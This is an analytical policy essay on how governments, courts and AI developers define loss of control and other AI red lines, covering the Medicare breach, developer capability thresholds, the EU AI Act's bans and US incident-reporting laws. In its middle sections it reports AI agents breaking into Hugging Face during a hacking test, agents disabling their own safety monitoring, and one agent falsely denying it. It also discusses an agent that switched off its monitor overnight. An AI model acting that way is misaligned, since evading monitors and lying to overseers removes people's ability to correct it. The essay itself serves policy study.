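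Neither "harmful conduct" nor "reasonable steps" has been defined yet, and the Medicare breach was an obvious test case for both terms. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says that he also avoided saying whether the breach would have violated the planned rules, and that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. A parliament can turn an incident into a prohibition much faster than custom can, as the EU did with AI "nudification" apps, but it must first decide what was wrong with the incident.

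Some restraint may be wise because, as Schauer warns, first cases can be unrepresentative, and a rule built around a harmless leak of statistics might suit few other incidents. But if the government says nothing about the law, the only detailed account of what happened is the developer's.

### "Benign" over-persistence

OpenAI has been fairly open about its agents' misbehaviour. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to a Fortune report that month. In the most serious known case, agents in an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said in July that it was responsible. It said the behaviour was unintended and that the agents were running without the safeguards of its public models (Fortune, 2026).

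The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after seeing new kinds of failure, then added monitoring and restored limited access.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

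These two cases closely resemble that of the overnight agent that switched off its monitor to finish a job. OpenAI's description has no legal force, because a company's statements are not state practice. It would start to matter if governments repeated it in a law, a regulator's guidance or a diplomatic note. "Loss of control" would then come to mean that an agent had turned against people for its own purposes. An agent that disabled its monitor because it pursued its task too zealously would count only as faulty, even if it had access to a power grid.

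Engineers have good reason to distinguish overzealous agents from hostile ones, because the two may need different fixes. But the distinction is a poor basis for a prohibition, because a regulator would have to prove an agent's motive. In October, even the developer could not explain why its agents had acted as they did. If the definition also adopted the Australian emphasis on minor harm, an agent would count as out of control only if it had a bad motive and caused serious harm, so the red line would cover little besides disasters.

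In its account of the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI also wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". A definition based on that phrase would cover the overnight agent if ten minutes without a monitor were dangerous. Without the word "dangerous", the definition would also cover an agent that deleted the wrong file, and governments would soon stop taking the definition seriously.

Australia could propose something between the two, in a letter to Washington like Webster's to the British. The letter might describe an agent as out of control when it gets past a barrier or monitor that people have set up and nobody can stop it in time, regardless of its motive or how small the damage is. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) reports that AI agents have got into US government websites too, which gives the United States some reason to answer.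 Like Ashburton, the United States could accept the definition and still deny that the Medicare breach met it.

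## Developers' first decisions that a threshold was crossed

Governments have barely begun to define loss of control, but AI companies already make decisions that resemble rulings. The leading developers have each written down capability thresholds, and before they release a strong new model, they have to decide whether it has reached one. These decisions bind nobody else, but regulators and treaty negotiators will probably start from them, because hardly anyone else has applied phrases like "significantly help" or "dramatic acceleration" to a real model.

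### How a company framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

A framework starts with a written threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Staff test each new model, for instance by asking it hard laboratory questions or measuring how much it helps novices. Company officials weigh the results and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer, the co-founder Sam McCandlish, oversees compliance with the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes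 a recommendation to the company's leaders.

If a developer decides that its model has reached a threshold, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. It then publishes a system card describing the tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models and its reasons for continuing.

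These thresholds are mostly standards. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find the same problem across the industry. They argue that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. The developer also writes the threshold, designs the tests, judges the results and chooses what to publish, which is more control than the WTO's judges ever had over a case.

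### Two thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about AI that automates AI research, because each model could then help build a stronger successor faster than people could check it. Their 2025 frameworks measured this capability differently.

| | OpenAI ("Critical") | Anthropic ("AI R&D-5") |
|---|---|---|
| Test of ability | An agent that is a superhuman research scientist | None at this level |
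| Test of speed | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average, in one year |
| Forecasts | Not mentioned | Count as well as observations |
| Consequence | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year for the world's most capable model. At that rate, it would grow 1,225-fold (35²) in two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

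Suppose a leading developer's model triples the pace of progress for a year but is still a worse scientist than the best humans. It crosses Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling, but not OpenAI's, which requires either a fivefold speed-up or a model better than the best human scientists. Another model might be a better scientist than anyone alive but speed up progress by only 50 per cent because its developer has too few chips to test its ideas. OpenAI's wording would require that company to stop development, while Anthropic's would let it continue unless it projected a doubling later.

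### Deciding about biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not determined that the model could. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, as highly capable in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework is similarly cautious and sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025, although the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

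These precautionary decisions set a useful precedent on the burden of proof, since the developer has to act unless it can show that the model is below the line. They do very little to clarify what the line means. The developers dealt with the consequences without conceding anything about the principle, as the Soviet Union did when it paid for Cosmos 954. The decisions also required fairly little sacrifice, because the companies had the safeguards ready and could still sell the product. A company might need much more than doubt to halt development.

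In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching this lower threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on such models and may continue to sell them. A treaty that made this threshold a red line would therefore ban a model already on sale.

The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can substitute for experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing chemical or biological weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic's footnotes make this more precise than most company thresholds. The user is a team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and there are perhaps a few hundred of the scarce experts. The model's help is measured against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year is good drafting, because otherwise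 each model could stay below the threshold by being only slightly more helpful than the last.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this higher threshold. A decision like this shows how much ability a model may have without crossing the threshold. The threshold covers the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, so a model that could do most of the steps might still fall below it. If Anthropic cleared a series of models, each a little stronger than the one before, the threshold could rise a long way in practice without anyone rewriting it. Outsiders could notice this only if the company published comparable test results along with its decisions.

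### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires the company to observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate. It must compare the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

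Doubling the rate of progress is very different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how different:

- Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments is fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
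- Easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, so after several months the necessary speed-up is perhaps ten times.

Cotra acknowledges that these assumptions are rough. But if they are even roughly right, a company would have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity long before one of doubled progress. Two thresholds that both use the word "double" can therefore be years of research effort apart.

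Anthropic used the paperwork for its stock market listing to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of that paperwork. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

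The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, contained the opposite conclusion about that model, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The filing did not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

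There is a good argument for counting forecasts, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and a company that waits for them will always act late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. A company that is confident about its next model will cross the threshold earlier than a less confident competitor with the same technology, and a company that wants to avoid crossing it can predict a slowdown.

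Anthropic's policy commits it to ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports with outside review, but does not require a halt when the threshold is crossed. The policy also lists stronger measures, but only as recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. OpenAI's 2025 wording would have required a halt at its own threshold for AI research. Treaty drafters who copied the two thresholds would therefore also have to decide whether crossing one should require a halt.

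### METR and the missing evidence

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, had criticised Anthropic's reasoning about AI research before. In May it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied in part on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small.

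Anthropic then gave METR much better access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

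The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
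| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure across all developers was lower, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026.

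The overall figure happens to match the threshold, but it does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If Anthropic was unusually slow in the earlier period, METR's comparison exaggerates the later speedup. METR also judged progress only on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. AP's (2026) summary of the finding, that development was around twice as quick as a year ago, omits these qualifications.

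METR's criticism of the August risk report was about a much smaller gap. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of private figures.

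"Less than two" therefore described the central estimate accurately but was misleading about what the company knew, because the measurements were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version in November that the threshold had apparently already been crossed. Four days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations.

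Readers can't settle this disagreement for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, a respectable reason if one thinks AI is already moving too fast. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe roughly what was missing and mark where its argument depended on the redacted evidence. But it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

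These terms were an improvement on those for a separate review of the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. Even so, a court would give little weight to an expert whose testimony one party could block.

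A government could review evidence that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Giving a regulator a standing right to read unredacted reports would be less dramatic, and the regulator could compare several companies.

### From private decision to public definition

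A company's decision could become a public definition in at least three ways. The most direct is through laws that hold developers to what they publish. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Suppose the developer of the overnight agent writes in its framework that it has lost control of an agent only after an hour without a monitor. Under such a law, an hour becomes the limit for that company, and a regulator who thinks ten minutes is too long needs another ground for objecting. The company's lawyers could also cite its past decisions to show that it had always read the clause the same way.

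But a company can keep its ambitious promises outside the scope of such a law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So the threshold that gets the most public attention may not be one a court would enforce.

In the European Union, the influence would come from regulators comparing developers with one another. The Code of Practice, which helps developers of the most advanced models show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. A regulator judging whether one developer's methods are good enough will naturally look at what the others do. If several leading companies add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a danger, a competitor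 that waits for proof will look careless. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's revisions as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, a regulator who relied on industry practice would have a weaker standard to apply.

Treaty drafters could also copy the companies' wording. The Global Call's organisers have proposed merging the main developers' thresholds so that campaigners could tell governments that every major company already supports a minimum red line. They suggested starting with the two 2025 thresholds for AI research, but complained that companies' red lines are often weak or vague.

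If the line is the "minimum" that both companies already accept, a model crosses it only when both would agree that it has. That excludes OpenAI's test of ability, because Anthropic had no equivalent, and Anthropic's forecasts, because OpenAI did not mention them. The remaining test is roughly a fivefold speed-up lasting at least three months. If the pace is normal for the rest of the year, the year would contain 5 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 2 years of progress, which just meets Anthropic's test as well. This line would be much laxer than either framework on its own. Drafters could instead prohibit whatever crosses either company's threshold, which would be safer, but then they could no longer claim that both companies had agreed to it.

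Another problem with all three routes is that they would change the decisions they depend on. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company came to see this as a perverse incentive not to declare one. The 2026 policy attaches milder consequences, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to announce in November that it had met the threshold for AI research. If governments turned that threshold into a red line, the next company in Anthropic's position would have a strong incentive to find that its figure fell just below it.

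An outside body should therefore make the decision once serious consequences depend on it. Anthropic accepts much of this argument and states in its policy that having third parties oversee all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### Companies that rewrite their own lines

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research. Courts, by contrast, can reinterpret a text but can rarely rewrite it between cases.

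| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research work, and two years of progress in one |
| February 2026 | One level: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or double the rate expected and double the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI |

Anthropic separated its two AI research thresholds in the March 2025 version of its policy to clarify which safeguards each required, according to its log of changes. The lower threshold covered models able to do an entry-level researcher's job. For these models, the company promised to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February 2026 version dropped the lower threshold, so a model that would have triggered this duty in January 2026 would have crossed no AI research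 threshold in March with the same abilities.

The July version kept the doubling but changed what has to double. In one of the policy's examples, normal progress is a 9-fold increase in effective compute each year, so double that rate is 9², or 81-fold. Under the 2025 wording, a year's growth had to reach about 1,000-fold. The 9-fold figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much a new baseline can change a threshold even when the threshold is still described as a doubling. The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August list updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons, so readers have to account for two changed definitions before comparing its results with those in the February report.

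Anthropic also removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Many people had read this as a binding promise, though a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. OpenAI has recently shown interest in limiting perplexity, which would change the measure again.

Banning such revisions would be a mistake. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the February version but became more positive, because they prefer honest constraints to commitments a company won't keep and think it is too early for the industry to settle on one approach. Sherwin's advice to treat early rules as provisional supports their view.

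Lawmakers could require a company that rewrites a threshold to apply the old version alongside the new one for a year and publish both results. The results would show if a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and the company would then have to defend the change as it applied to that model.

If a treaty referred to "the developer's published threshold", the developer could in effect amend the treaty by revising the threshold. If the treaty copied Anthropic's July wording instead, no company could change it, but someone would still have to establish how fast AI progressed before AI began helping to develop it, and much of the data for that belongs to the companies.

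## Guidance and enforcement after a ban is enacted

A ban in legislation stays the same until lawmakers change it, unlike a company's own threshold, which the company can rewrite at any time. The most developed example for AI is article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a closed list of prohibited practices. The EU adopted it in June 2024 with eight entries, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, and added two more in July 2026.

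The original bans applied from 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, published guidelines explaining the bans. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* puts their length at well over 100 pages. Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, became available in August 2025. But the rules on enforcing the bans, which are in article 5, applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), and in May 2026 governments were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. So for 18 months companies had to obey bans that regulators could not properly enforce, although anyone harmed by a breach could already go to a national court.

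### Taxpayers, families and drivers

The entry on social scoring covers the use of AI to evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It prohibits this use if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did, or that takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered only public authorities, but the final ban covers companies too.

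The guidelines explain these phrases mainly through examples:

| Words of the ban | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in an "unrelated" context | A tax authority picks returns to inspect by income and assets, but also by people's social habits and internet connections | A lender scores customers on their income, debts and other financial circumstances |
| "Unjustified or disproportionate" treatment | An agency singles out families for child protection checks partly because of missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines | An insurer charges more to a driver whose car has recorded speeding, if the increase matches the risk |

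The Commission also reads "over a certain period of time" as excluding a single rating made in one specific context, though it warns companies not to use this to get around the ban.

A tax authority can learn from this that it may use software to pick returns, and that it could probably make the tool in the example lawful by removing two kinds of data. But the test in the examples differs slightly from the one in the statute. The statutory test is whether the treatment happens in a context related to the one the data came from, while the examples mostly depend on whether the data are relevant to the decision. For example, a lender might score people on how punctually they pay their phone bills. That is relevant to whether they will repay a loan, so it appears to be allowed under the guidelines, but a judge who read the statute strictly might decide that a phone contract and a mortgage are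 different contexts.

### Why the guidelines bind nobody but their author

Courts do not have to follow the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes them as non-binding, and LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that authoritative interpretation remains with the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, enacted the list of prohibited practices in Article 5, and the Commission accepts that only legislation can modify it. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the list, but if those guidelines bound the courts, the Commission could in effect amend the list alone.

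The guidelines still have some legal effect on the Commission itself. EU courts have held in other fields that it may not depart from its published guidelines without good reason, because companies in the same position deserve the same treatment.

A different meaning would probably come from an appeal. If a national authority fined the lender over the phone bills and the lender challenged the fine in a national court, that court could ask the Court of Justice what "unrelated" means. A court of last resort normally has to ask. The answer usually takes more than a year, but in practice it settles the question for every court and authority in the EU. National authorities can also change the meaning less visibly by never pursuing a certain kind of case, and authorities in the 27 countries may choose differently.

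In 2023 the Court of Justice broadly interpreted the EU data protection rule that restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is already such a decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning applied to article 5 could extend the ban to companies that sell social scores but never use them.

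### Twenty-two months without a decision

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision or a fine under article 5, and no national court appears to have asked the Court of Justice about that article. The Commission's AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented.

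The first serious test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed to in October. Article 5's list of bans has no entry on loss of control, so an agent that escapes supervision comes under the Act's separate duties for developers of the most advanced models. When the Commission consulted governments on the list, one suggested considering a ban on AI intended to develop or spread harmful malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the danger and set the idea aside for monitoring.

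The lack of cases also makes the list harder to revise. Governments told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked, and preferred to wait. Waiting is sensible in any one year, but if nobody enforces the bans, governments will never get that experience, and the guidelines' invented examples will remain the only account of what the list means.

### Fines for scraping faces before the ban

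European regulators penalized face scraping before the ban on it took effect. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that identifies people from a picture. Regulators fined it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which doesn't mention scraping. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

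The regulators found that the GDPR applied to Clearview, which had no office in the EU, because it was monitoring people there. They also found that it had no legal basis for collecting the photographs, since its commercial interest did not outweigh the privacy of people who had never expected to end up in a police database. So by February 2025, when article 5 of the AI Act began to prohibit using AI to build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, several authorities had already treated the best-known example as illegal.

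The new ban makes a regulator's job easier because the regulator doesn't have to weigh the company's interests against the public's. It is also narrower than the earlier decisions. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a developer who collects images of faces to train a model that draws fictitious people, though the GDPR may still apply. The general rule came after several decisions, which is roughly the order Schauer and Sherwin recommend, except that nearly all the experience came from one company.

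Case law developed more slowly where a court disagreed with the regulator. Britain's regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal threw out the fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign police and security agencies, and a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. More than three years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction.

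Neither route has made Clearview obey. In 2023 France penalized the company another €5.2 million because it had sent no proof that it was complying with the first order. Article 5 gives the company clearer notice of what is banned, but a French regulator still has no assets to seize.

### Grok and the missing ban

The AI Act's negotiators did not plan to ban "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, recalled that "bans were considered almost toxic", especially by governments, and that only a massive scandal across several countries could have changed their minds (Andrews, in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*).

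Such a scandal broke around the start of 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, used it to replace women's clothes with bikinis in photographs and, in some cases, to sexualise children. European Newsroom reported that Musk's company restricted the feature in mid-January.

Official documents connect this scandal to the ban, but the law itself does not. The European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), a briefing of 19 January, names Grok as the reason for that week's debate. The recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), name no company and refer only to developments since 2024, including the widespread use of AI to make such images. The timing supports the connection. The Commission's draft of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council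 and Parliament both added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for AI nudification apps to be banned under the AI Act (MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026)) and asked the Commission whether the Act's existing prohibitions already covered them (CADE Project's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*). Digital Watch's *EU considers further action against Grok over AI nudification concerns* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told members that current digital rules allowed regulators to respond. In late January, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

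That law regulates only how a platform manages risks, not the individual image or the app that made it. At the hearing Andrews covered, Commission official Prabhat Agarwal said investigations are long because companies tend to fight over whether the Commission has used the right procedure.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reports that in March the Commission told a member of Parliament by letter that the AI Act's existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. This was surely right. The ban on manipulation, one of the closer entries, is about AI that distorts people's decisions, and an app that makes a fake nude image of a woman does not lead her to decide anything. If the Commission had stretched that entry in its guidelines, the first company to be fined could have asked a court to ignore the guidelines. The recitals justify an explicit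 ban on sexual deepfakes by citing an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition" and clarity for companies about their duties. They also defend the ban as a restriction on free expression that is "prescribed by law", which would have been difficult to argue if the restriction had rested on a creative reading of an existing ban.

The Act requires the Commission to review the list every year, but the review contributed almost nothing here. The first one was due in August 2025 and came out in May 2026. It reported that most of the governments consulted saw no need to change the list. But they had said so at a meeting in May 2025, months before the scandal, and by the time the review appeared their own negotiators had proposed a new entry. Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

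### Bikinis and reasonable safeguards

The new text is much more detailed than the entry on social scoring. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate entry covers child sexual abuse material. A user breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A company that puts a system on the market can break it in two ways:

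- the system is intended to produce the material; or
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users need no significant technical modification to get it, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A ban on apps built for the purpose is a full red line, since no safeguard makes such an app lawful. But the developer of a general image generator may keep selling it if its filters are good enough. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

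The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people if they show no intimate parts and nothing sexually explicit. The ban would therefore probably not cover a fake picture of an adult woman in an ordinary bikini, although pictures like that were a large part of the original outcry. Other laws may still forbid them. The exclusion makes sense as a protection for clothing retailers and artists, but it also shows that a carefully drafted ban can leave out much of what prompted it.

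The same wording could be useful for the overnight agent. A developer would breach the line if disabling the monitor was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the developer had no adequate safeguard against it. The developer might be excused for the first ten-minute gap in the logs, but once the engineer had found it, a second gap would be hard to call unforeseeable.

### The first day of the ban

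The ban applied from 2 December 2026. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. It also published draft guidelines on the new entries that day, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes.

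One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, but the problem will probably last. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found eight members, all women, in manipulated sexual images still online, and another 22 on pages that linked their names to tools for making such images. They argue that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, so they would give duties to the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that these sites depend on. These companies have more to lose in Europe than an anonymous website does, which is also why the Commission wrote to Apple and Google first.

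### What American states make developers report

The main American state laws on frontier AI don't ban any behaviour by an AI system. Besides holding large developers to their published frameworks, they require reports of serious incidents, so their closest approach to a legal definition of losing control is the definition of an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

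- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

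A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law doesn't define loss of control, and because it requires an injury, it excludes most cases that would test the phrase. The overnight agent hurt nobody. It might come under the fourth item, but it switched its monitor off openly and left the gap in the logs, so its developer could deny that it had deceived anyone. An agent that later lied about what it had done would fit better, if somebody could also show a catastrophic risk, which in California means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Based on the public facts, OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably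 wasn't reportable there either.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definition of a reportable incident but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline gives officials more time to act, but it doesn't require reports of incidents outside the definition.

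According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. It was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, at the same time as New York's law, with audits beginning in 2028. An auditor who reads the logs could find an incident that the developer had classified as harmless, whereas officials in California and New York depend on the developer's own classification.

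California also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of an incident, although the events of 2026 have tested that definition most.

### Six months to add a ban

Domestic lawmakers can clearly move faster than treaty negotiators, but the EU's speed varied a great deal.

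| | Original eight bans | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal or first call to adoption | 38 months | 6 months |
| From adoption to application | 8 months | 5 months |
| Commission guidelines | 2 days after the bans applied | Draft on the day the ban applied |
| Enforcement rules in force | 18 months after the bans applied | On the day the ban applied |

The second column makes the EU look slightly better than it should. A law amending the AI Act was already under negotiation in January 2026, so legislators only had to add an article to it. The harm was also easy to show and describe, and some of the victims were members of Parliament. An AI agent that mutes its monitor for ten minutes would be unlikely to get the same attention, at least until one did serious damage.

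The Commission twice published its guidance too late for companies to prepare. The delay mattered less for the nudification ban, because legislators had put many of the examples in the recitals five months earlier. Drafters who expect guidance to be late could do the same, but they would then have to argue about the examples before adoption, when governments have the most reason to weaken them.

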